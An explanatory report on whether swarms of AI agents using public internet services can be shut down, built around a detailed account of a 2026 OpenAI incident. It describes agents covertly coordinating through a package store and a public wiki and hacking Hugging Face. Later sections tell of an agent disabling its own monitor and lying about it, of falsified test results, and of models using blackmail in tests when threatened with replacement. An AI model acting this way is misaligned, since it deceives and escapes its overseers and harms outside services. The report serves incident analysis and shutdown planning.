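# Can swarms of AI agents that use public internet services be shut down?

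## What would have to be switched off?

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as running code or opening web pages. It works step by step on a task from a person or company, sometimes for hours, with little supervision. Agents that share information or divide work among themselves, with or without a leader, form a swarm. Companies deliberately build many swarms to finish large jobs faster. In 2026, however, groups of agents coordinated in ways nobody had permitted. They left messages for one another on public wikis and in a package store (a server from which programs download ready-made software components), and their developer was slow to notice. Lawmakers in the United States have since proposed requiring "kill switches", which are mechanisms set up in advance to stop an AI system quickly.

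A running agent usually uses several computers, which may belong to several companies. Switching off the computers that run the model shuts the agent down, but switching off some of the others barely slows it.

### A coding agent and its parts

Suppose a small firm that sells accounting software uses a coding agent, rented from an AI developer, to fix a bug in its invoicing program.

The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has produced. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In this example, the developer has the file and runs the model on specialised chips in a data centre in Oregon. Running a trained model is called inference. A program called the harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces text. If the text contains a request to run a command, the harness passes the command on and sends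 the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Fixing a difficult bug might take a few hundred cycles.

The commands run elsewhere, in a sandbox, which is an isolated, often short-lived virtual computer. The firm rents it from a cloud company in Frankfurt. A third company, a code host where programmers store and share their work, holds the invoicing program's source code. The agent needs a credential to read and change that code. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service.

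The agent ends the day by saving a notes file to the code host, listing what it tried and what remains to do. The next morning, one or more new sessions start by reading the file. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described coding agents that hand over written artifacts in this way to carry context between sessions. The notes file is a coordination channel, meaning any place where agents leave messages for one another, and many places qualify even though nobody built them for that. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of the year's incidents, Raftari (2026) observes that shared infrastructure can become a means of communication without being designed as one.

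If the firm tries to stop the agent by deleting its sandbox, the part the firm can see, it may interrupt the agent only briefly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why. The company's engineers first put the harness, the session's log and the sandbox in one container, and when the container failed, the session was lost. To fix this, they separated the parts. If a sandbox fails now, the harness reports the failure to the model as an ordinary error, and a new sandbox can replace it. The harness can also be replaced, because the log is stored outside it and a new harness can resume from the last recorded event. This design protects long jobs from failures, but it can also let an agent continue after someone deliberately deletes its sandbox. There may also be no sandbox to delete. In the same product, a session that never runs a tool never starts a sandbox, according to Anthropic's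 *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026).

Revoking the credential does more, because it cuts the agent off from the firm's code, although the agent keeps running. Anthropic's design makes this fairly simple. The agent never handles the code host's token itself, and the tokens for many other services stay in a vault outside the sandbox, so someone who wants to cut off access knows where to go. This is true only of credentials that a person issued on purpose. An agent that has found others while working may have access that nobody has recorded.

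Deleting the notes costs tomorrow's sessions their head start and leaves today's session alone.

Stopping the inference stops the agent, because without new output from the model there are no new commands. What remains is a rented computer (the sandbox), a string of characters (the token) and a text file (the notes). Programs the agent has already started in the sandbox can keep running, so somebody still has to close the sandbox afterwards.

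### Two meanings of "decentralised"

A swarm of AI agents can be decentralised in two different ways. Its messages may be spread over many public websites, and its computation may be spread over many owners. A swarm can have scattered messages while all of its inference happens inside one company, so scattered messages don't show that it has no off switch.

That seems to have been the situation on the wikis. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a September 2026 analysis by outside researchers at collusion.wiki, counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Most of the activity was on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had no connection with the people who ran it. By 19 June an administrator was deleting the agents' pages, but they kept writing. Internet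 addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, after agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. They resumed only on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers conclude that OpenAI probably intervened. They infer this from timing, since they could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not what happened inside the company. The inference is a good one because the activity continued through several days of deletions on the wiki, then stopped overnight, apparently because of something that happened on the agents' side.

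The reverse arrangement is also possible. A thousand hobbyists could each run an agent at home, with all the agents reading and writing on one forum. The forum's owner could break up the swarm in an afternoon, but all thousand agents would still be running. Botnets, which are networks of infected computers that obey a remote operator, have often been arranged in roughly this way, with machines belonging to thousands of strangers and only a few points of control.

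A shutdown therefore depends more on how widely the computation is spread than on how widely the messages are. Closing a channel can be well worth doing, because agents that cannot share what they find may be less effective and less dangerous. But the agents will still be running and may find another channel.

### Who holds the switch

Three hosting cases cover most of the ground.

In the developer-hosted case, the model runs on its developer's computers for the developer's own work, such as training, testing or internal programming. One organisation owns the weights, the chips, the sandboxes and usually the network between them, so this is technically the easiest case to shut down. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's article in Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, on stopping a system at local level: "You literally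 unplug a cable." The developer may not choose to do so, however. In late June 2026 an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using an internal package store as a message board, and the responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. In July, agents in the same research environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In the rented case, a customer reaches the model through an account, as the accounting firm does, and several parties can each shut down part of the system. The developer can stop the inference by ending a session or suspending the account. The customer can cancel the job and revoke the credentials it issued. The sandbox may belong to either of them or to a third company. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers choose between sandboxes on its own cloud and on infrastructure that they control. Other firms now sell kill switches.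 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The developer often lacks the context to tell whether odd behaviour in a customer's account is a problem or exactly what the customer is paying for.

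In the self-hosted case, the model runs from weights on machines that its developer does not control. The developer may have published or licensed the weights, or somebody may have stolen them. The developer then cannot switch the model off, but whoever operates the machines can, and so can whoever supplies the building, the connection or the electricity. Such machines can be hard to find. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, points out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, notes that people can use and modify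 open models with little oversight, which makes early detection harder.

A contract can make it unclear which case applies. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm for private deployment. The firm adapts the model and runs it in a colocation data centre, which leases space and power for other people's machines. Despite the licence, the developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware, so for the purposes of a shutdown this is self-hosting. The developer can send a legal demand, but it is the data centre's operator that can cut the connection.

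The case can also change during an incident if a copy of the weights gets out. If an agent only breaks into someone else's server, it can reach more systems, but its inference still runs where it did before. Reports of agents "escaping" often don't distinguish between these two events, but the difference determines whether the original owner can still stop the agents.

### The layers at which a stop can act

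*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares AI kill switches to the safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when hazardous conditions arise. An AI kill switch would interrupt a system's operation, or restrict the activities that contribute to an ongoing harmful incident. The guide describes each possible switch by the level at which it acts, the owner who has technical control over it, and the actions that owner can take. The switch's owner need not be the AI's developer or owner.

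The industrial comparison is most useful for showing how AI differs. A refinery's engineers decide years in advance how much pressure is too much, the company that owns the reactor also owns the valve, and the chemicals do not adapt when the valve closes. For AI, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incidents by whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is not, as when interacting agents accidentally fall into a runaway pattern, a pre-set circuit breaker like those that halt stock trading should be enough, because the trouble ends when the connection does. If the system adapts, Gruetzemacher expects responders to need a planned series of escalating measures. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley,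 who also spoke to Hall, called a single switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

Swarms that use public services can usefully be divided into six layers: the model, the accounts, the coordination channel, the network, the chips and the power supply.

| Layer | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whoever runs the inference | End one session | Take the model offline for all users | Copies run by others; programs already started in a sandbox |
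| Accounts | The provider that issued the credential; the account's owner | Revoke one token | Suspend a whole customer | Agents with credentials that nobody has listed |
| Coordination channel | The site owner, code host or package-store operator | Remove a page or block one user | Stop all new writing on the site | All the agents, without that channel |
| Network | The data-centre operator; internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect a facility | The model, and any connection that the block missed |
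| Chips | The data-centre operator; in some proposals, a licensing authority | Disconnect one chip | Withhold permission to run from many chips | Chips outside the scheme |
| Power | The data-centre operator; the utility or grid operator | Switch off one rack | Cut a site's grid supply | Sites with backup power; copies at other sites |

The collateral damage from a shutdown, meaning the harm to legitimate users of the same service, depends on how many of them share the thing being switched off. Its level in the table is a poor guide to that harm. Colgan and colleagues rank responses by severity, from monitoring through revoked credentials and a shutdown of the model to disconnection from the electrical grid, which they put last because it is the least precise and the costliest. But CSET's guide finds both narrow and blunt actions within each level. A network block can cover one address or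 a great many. Hardly anyone would notice if a single chip were physically disconnected, whereas using software to take a popular model offline could halt work at thousands of companies.

More precise shutdowns require more information. A developer must identify a session to end it, but someone who knows only which building the agents are running in can still cut its power. Broad actions therefore appeal mainly to people who know little about what they are trying to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues make a similar point with two incidents. A malicious customer of a commercial model is a fairly contained problem, which the provider could handle by filtering addresses, restricting access to the model or blocking the customer's harness. An agent that has left its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader switches at once, and their owners would have to coordinate.

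Companies already end sessions and revoke tokens every day, but controls built into chips are mostly still proposals. Nitzberg suggests a keep-alive signal, where each data-center chip would stop unless an authorised message arrived every minute or so. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

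### The steps of a shutdown

Several steps come before switching off a swarm. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, following the standard cycle for computer-security incidents published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Somani and colleagues use detection, escalation and containment. For a swarm on public websites, it helps to divide the process into smaller steps, because different people may hold the information needed for each one. Somebody has to notice the activity, attribute it to an operator, locate the computers, obtain the authority to shut them down, do so, and prevent the swarm from returning.

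Operators can learn of an attack days before they realise that their own agents carried it out, even when they are looking. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents on 16 July, and that OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected it. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own only on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking some exposed Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

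Defenders would also have to find where the model is running. A website's owner sees the address a visit came from, but that address may belong to a sandbox or an intermediary service, and the model itself may be on another continent. Vermeer is confident in local cut-offs provided that defenders know where the system is running. Colgan and colleagues list being unable to physically find an agent's infrastructure as one way a power shutdown could fail.

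The authority to stop agents depends partly on law and partly on habit. Inside a company, the obstacle is often that stopping an agent causes losses and the evidence for doing so is incomplete. Vermeer thinks incentives discourage using a kill switch even where one would be trivial to build. OpenAI has since changed its default in uncertain cases from letting the run continue to pausing it. According to Axios, once its monitoring raises an alert about an agent that appears to be doing something dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Outside the company, an order has to reach someone who can carry it out, and CSET's guide notes that issuing one may involve working out who owns the shutdown mechanism and how to contact them.

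| Step | Developer-hosted | Rented | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer's monitoring, or an outside complaint | Developer, customer or victim | Most likely a victim, site owner or hosting company |
| Attribute | Match the activity to internal runs | Match it to a customer account | Identify an operator, who may be unknown |
| Locate | Developer's own records | Developer's records for the model; another provider's for the sandbox | Trace each machine through its host or network |
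| Obtain authority | A staff decision | A staff decision under the contract | The operator's or host's consent, or a legal order |
| Act | End the run | End the session or suspend the account | Disconnect or shut down each machine |
| Prevent return | Repair the environment and replace credentials before restarting | Close the remaining access and watch for new accounts | Find the other copies of the weights |

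The guide also includes the question of how anyone will verify that an intervention worked, which is difficult to answer for swarms. When posts stop appearing on a wiki, the agents may have stopped, or they may be writing somewhere else. The developer can check its own logs, but the wiki's administrator can only wait to see whether the posts resume.

Containment stops a system from acting or spreading. Eradication removes every working copy, and the difference matters for preventing a return. Gruetzemacher, writing about possible catastrophes far larger than anything seen in 2026, accepts that a system may survive in a contained state for a while, but warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat would restore the original danger. For an accidental swarm, neutralising the threat may only require disabling the mechanism through which the agents coordinate. An adversarial system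 could be much harder to remove, since dormant copies might outlast the shutdown.

What a responder has to switch off depends on who holds the model's weights. A developer with the only copy can contain the model for as long as its controls work, and can study it in the meantime. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, responders can still contain a particular swarm by finding the machines it runs on, but eradicating the model would mean finding every copy of the file, including copies on disconnected disks.

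## Can a developer stop agents that run on its own computers?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had nearly every advantage that a developer can have over a swarm. Only OpenAI held the weights of the model that did most of the damage, the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the agents exchanged messages through OpenAI's own package store. Staff stopped the agents within hours of deciding to do so. By then 68 days had passed since the first message, and some people at the company had known about the messages for more than seven weeks.

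On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the episode. It includes a table of events timed to the minute (in UTC), so readers can work out how long each step took.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. This kind of training runs many agents on separate tasks, each in its own sandbox, and rewards success. OpenAI had not allowed many of these agents to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they could install software from a package store, which ran on a commercial program called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that needed a file it could not reach for its task left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found similar notes and were adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they did not have to break into anything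 to do this.

By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using what others had posted. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

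The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network for open connections. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also saw that agents in the test were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the evening before.

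OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One reason may be that the run was testing how well the models could hack, so anyone investigating an alert would expect to find hacking. The company had probably already intervened five days earlier, when its agents stopped posting on the German-language wiki.

Staff mounted a full response only after the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, they found a permanent user account that nobody had authorised and other signs that someone had taken over the store at administrator level. They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning. They also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, removed the shared login from new work and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company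 that makes Artifactory.

The responders worked quickly and competently on the problem they thought they had. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. An internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the board, but only as a side effect.

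### Why clearing the board failed

The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. An agent made the first entry on a new board at 16:01 on 8 July, 62 hours and 45 minutes after the rebuilt store came online.

Even that figure makes the repair look more effective than it was, because the relevant agents were not running for much of that time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the first runs in its data to about 21:00 on 7 July. Measured from then, agents reached the internet again after about three hours and began a new board after about 19 hours. OpenAI had invited the three researchers to examine what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies ways of controlling them.

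The rebuild had removed the old messages, the shared login and one known weakness. It had not changed the model or removed the store, which the agents still needed to install software. Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was up. In a later review of one of that model's training runs, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as the run went on. Training had reinforced the habit of looking for other agents in shared systems, and wiping the board did not remove that habit from the model's weights.

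The agents also had the same motive as before. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on one could keep working for days, and OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

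Setting up a new board also took little work. Wijk and colleagues date the main board, which most of the agents went on to use, to about 23:00 on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication inside the store went through the main board, so closing that board would have interrupted nearly all of it for a while. But agents were already using an earlier, less popular board elsewhere in the store and passing some files to one another outside the store, and they could have switched to these alternatives.

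The episode shows that clearing a channel achieves little if the developer then restarts the same model on the same impossible tasks, with access to the same shared service. It doesn't prove that a developer can't keep agents from communicating. Nobody rebuilding the store in July was trying to get rid of a message board, and people who knew what to look for might have kept one from coming back for much longer.

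### The runs that ended on 12 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

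On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data for the first time. Within 26 minutes, working credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the board. The agents then ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

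Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few declined on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data, but the attack continued.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity on the board fell steeply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

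Nobody seems to have intended this. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the runs, because so many ended together and the investigators had not seen agents discussing a shared deadline. They say they don't know the cause, and they did not examine how individual runs ended.

If they are right, an accident did more to slow the attack than any decision OpenAI had made up to that point. The accident also provides about the closest thing in the record to a clean comparison between two ways of stopping a swarm. On 6 July the agents lost their messages and their login, and they restored the board in a day. On 12 July many of them lost their inference, and the coordinators did not come back, although the board was still readable and had all their notes on it.

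The comparison is imperfect because agents may have been losing interest in Hugging Face anyway, having found little there that helped them with the test. Killing a large part of the swarm, including its busiest organisers, badly weakened it but did not stop it. The agents that were still running carried on, and on the morning of 13 July agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's store.

### Ten days of shutting down

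At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts connected with the store. Staff began ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

In between, agents stole more credentials, and by 14:43 they had used them to read 956 stored secrets, meaning passwords and keys. They took control of one of the machines running the store, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Some of the day's activity came from agents running on a different unreleased model. These agents found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind, and another agent can use that material even if the two have never exchanged messages.

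The last agent action in OpenAI's table of key events was at 17:34, three minutes before staff began ending the runs. The only later entry is for 00:55 on 20 July, when responders deleted the new administrator account. OpenAI chose which events to include, so the table does not prove that every agent stopped at once, but it is consistent with agents stopping when their inference ends.

In the first hours of 20 July the responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories (sections of the store) that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the sandboxes' outbound network access and began removing the package store from that environment. Because they acted against the model, the accounts, the channel and the network together, it is harder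 to tell from the response of 20 July than from the accident of 12 July which measure mattered most.

Turning off the model itself took longer. By 23 July staff had locked away the weights and reported that all work using that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On 28 July it updated its first public statement about the incident to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers (OpenAI, 2026). The next day staff found another version from the same family still running, and shut that down too.

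| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First message in the store, 12 May | Staff begin ending runs, 19 July | 68 days |
| Alert after which the run continued, 27 June | Staff begin ending runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Rebuilt store online, 6 July | First entry on a new board, 8 July | 62 hours 45 minutes |
| First disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | Staff begin ending runs, 19 July | 8 days 13 hours |
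| Alert, 19 July | Staff begin ending runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert, 19 July | Last known version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

During the 22 days, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations between 5 and 7 July to repair the store, then restarted them. It did not end runs because of the agents' behaviour until 19 July, and it kept the test off after that.

OpenAI took ten days to switch off its own model on its own machines, but containment took only about a day. By the end of 20 July, it had blocked the test and cut off the sandboxes. It spent the other nine days finding every copy in use. Researchers save many versions of a model during training, each of which can run without the others, and this model was handling little traffic. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage instead of deleting them.

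### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood, saw far more than outsiders usually do. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning about what to do next. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

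Their access was also limited. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn from its own researchers as well. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not catch those agents lying, but doubt they would have noticed if the agents had lied.

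The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. It therefore offers no check on the judgement of 27 June, the response of 19 July or the shutdowns that followed. The public account of these steps comes from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security company it engaged, helped to validate the main findings. OpenAI has been open about this incident but less so about its agents' activity on outside websites, including the wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed that activity.

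OpenAI's account and the investigators' account are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify records of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors see. The investigators found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The tests involved were small and obvious, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not human staff. Perhaps the two statements refer to different logs. Whether they do matters to anyone who plans to rely on such records during a shutdown.

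### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra models, the rule covers all work with tools.

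Under a new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people who receive the page may end the run themselves. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

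The responders to the 27 June alert correctly identified a message board and agents moving through the network, but they let the run continue. To do that under the new pause rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it was not. A pause that day would have come 14 days before the breach at Hugging Face. On 19 July, half an hour for the notification and another half hour for the decision would have led to a pause by about 13:00, before the most serious events that OpenAI lists for that afternoon.

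The rule looks slower when applied to the attack itself. On 11 July, agents took only 26 minutes to go from the first disclosure of data to sharing working credentials. A person who used the full half-hour would have paused the run after the agents had shared the credentials, but still in time to prevent most of what followed. This delay is the best argument for automatic termination.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which means before the early morning of 10 July and perhaps as early as the 8th. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote about their plans with little disguise. But OpenAI was testing the monitors on a case it already knew in detail, and during its inquiry it had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the monitors may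 still miss the next incident. Even after a page, people must decide whether to stop the agents. People at OpenAI had seen the board in late May and again in June without any monitor of this kind, so improving how staff decide what to do probably matters more than helping them notice a problem.

Every false alarm that staff cannot dismiss in half an hour now also interrupts someone's research, and OpenAI has not said in either of its August accounts how often that happens. If it happens often, people will be tempted to explain alerts away, as they may have done in June. The company has accepted larger disruptions than this. It paused a major form of training for the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of another new model after incidents in which steps that each looked acceptable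 led to a result that nobody would have approved.

Anthropic has put the steps in a different order. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. This removes the half-hour in which agents can do damage. A false alarm ends one task, which is a small loss when the task is a test but might be a large one if it were a week of useful work.

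Stopping agents is also easier if fewer of them misbehave. The July agents ran without the instructions and filters that OpenAI applies to its products, because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and harness could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. A developer's agents can therefore be most capable and least restrained in its own test environment. Turning on all the protections there would spoil some of the measurements, so containment and the ability to stop a run are especially important when the developer hosts the agents.

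### Would the next swarm be as easy to stop?

Two months before the attack, METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. All four companies cooperated. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that agents could start small rogue deployments at all four companies but were unlikely to keep one hidden from an investigation. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and expected the company to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most.

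The July incident was not quite a rogue deployment in this sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. Still, the forecast about detection holds up fairly well. An internal team noticed the message board about two weeks after the first note, and the agents lasted less than six hours once a serious investigation began on 19 July. But the forecast assumes that someone who notices will investigate, and OpenAI took more than seven weeks to do so, which meant the agents did not have to be good at hiding.

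Monitoring may also fail to alert the developer because agents switch it off. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases from its internal coding work. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may have been following instructions too literally or had some tendency to avoid being watched.

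The distinction matters less for a shutdown than for training. The half-hour in OpenAI's procedure starts when someone is paged, which requires an alert. So agents must not be able to change the alerting system in the course of ordinary work, whatever their reasons. OpenAI had made a similar point in August, when it wrote that companies should assume that models may attack the controls themselves and should use several independent ones.

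Visible reasoning may also become a weaker source of warnings. OpenAI's claim about the extra day of warning depends on the July agents' habit of spelling out even their attempts at deception. If a later model did the same things but wrote less about them, the monitor would have less evidence, and the warning might come only when the security tools detected the damage, as on 19 July.

A model might also resist being switched off. The Jerusalem Post reported that in simulated tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes used blackmail or similar misconduct when they were threatened with replacement.

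A developer can rely less on catching agents in the act by cutting off their access to the live web. Anthropic did this for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This is not direct evidence about swarms, and in an earlier set of cybersecurity incidents Anthropic found that each had involved a single copy of Claude, with no attempt to coordinate with other agents. But cutting off access would limit a swarm too, even if nobody is watching and the agents write down nothing about their plans. It also makes some tests less realistic, since many of the tasks people give to agents involve the live web. The developer has to block every route to the internet, including indirect ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging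 Face had no direct access to the internet, but they reached it through the package store.

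## Could the owners of public websites stop the agents using them?

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was also running agents that it did allow onto the live web, to look up answers to research questions. They were supposed to read pages without writing on them, but they found ways to write and used other people's websites to pass messages. Investigators later found traces of them on a German-language wiki for programmers, a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. The owner of such a site can delete a page, block a visitor or close the site, but none of these stops the agent from running. In the best-documented case, the people running the site could not keep the agents off its pages.

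### Six weeks on the DSE wiki

Anyone could edit the German site, DSE wiki. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides its server space and software, but someone else operates it. Researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, found the agents' pages in late August while looking for unauthorised agent activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the researchers asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, and followed the patterns.

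The agents were answering timed sets of questions, usually five to a set, on subjects such as employment statistics. In one example, they believed they had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43.5-minute break before a second question they had not yet seen. An agent that already knew a later question, or its answer, could save the others a lot of work. The task was not dangerous, which Mowshowitz thinks is one of the more important facts about the case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, by contrast, were taking a hacking test.

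Edit histories show that agents tried to edit a different public wiki on 11 May and made their first successful edit on DSE wiki on 24 May. They began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. On 16 June the activity jumped, and the agents started to address one another directly and pool their answers. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from brief returns on 1 and 2 July. The researchers at collusion.wiki count about 18,000 posts, whereas Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. The larger figure probably includes neighbouring wikis, since the researchers say most of the activity was on DSE wiki.

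The claim that OpenAI stopped the agents is still an inference, based partly on the first visits by OpenAI-related addresses on 21 June. The researchers found that 33 such addresses visited the wiki on 26 June, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity they attribute to individuals at OpenAI. So a fair number of staff were probably reading the wiki four days after the agents had left it. The next day, other staff at OpenAI decided to let a different group of agents continue after an alert.

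OpenAI first responded on 4 September, saying it would review the report once it was out and denying that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A day later it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". In a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI says its agents "wrote to several internet sites" and that its disclosure practices need to expand. The company did not immediately reply when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

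According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. That would put their discovery in late July or August, which is hard to reconcile with the visits in June unless some engineers knew well before the executives did.

### A hundred deletions a day

Business Today (2026) reports that the wiki's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June. The moderator took them for spam, a sensible guess because hardly anyone had edited the site for ten years and odd pages full of links were now appearing.

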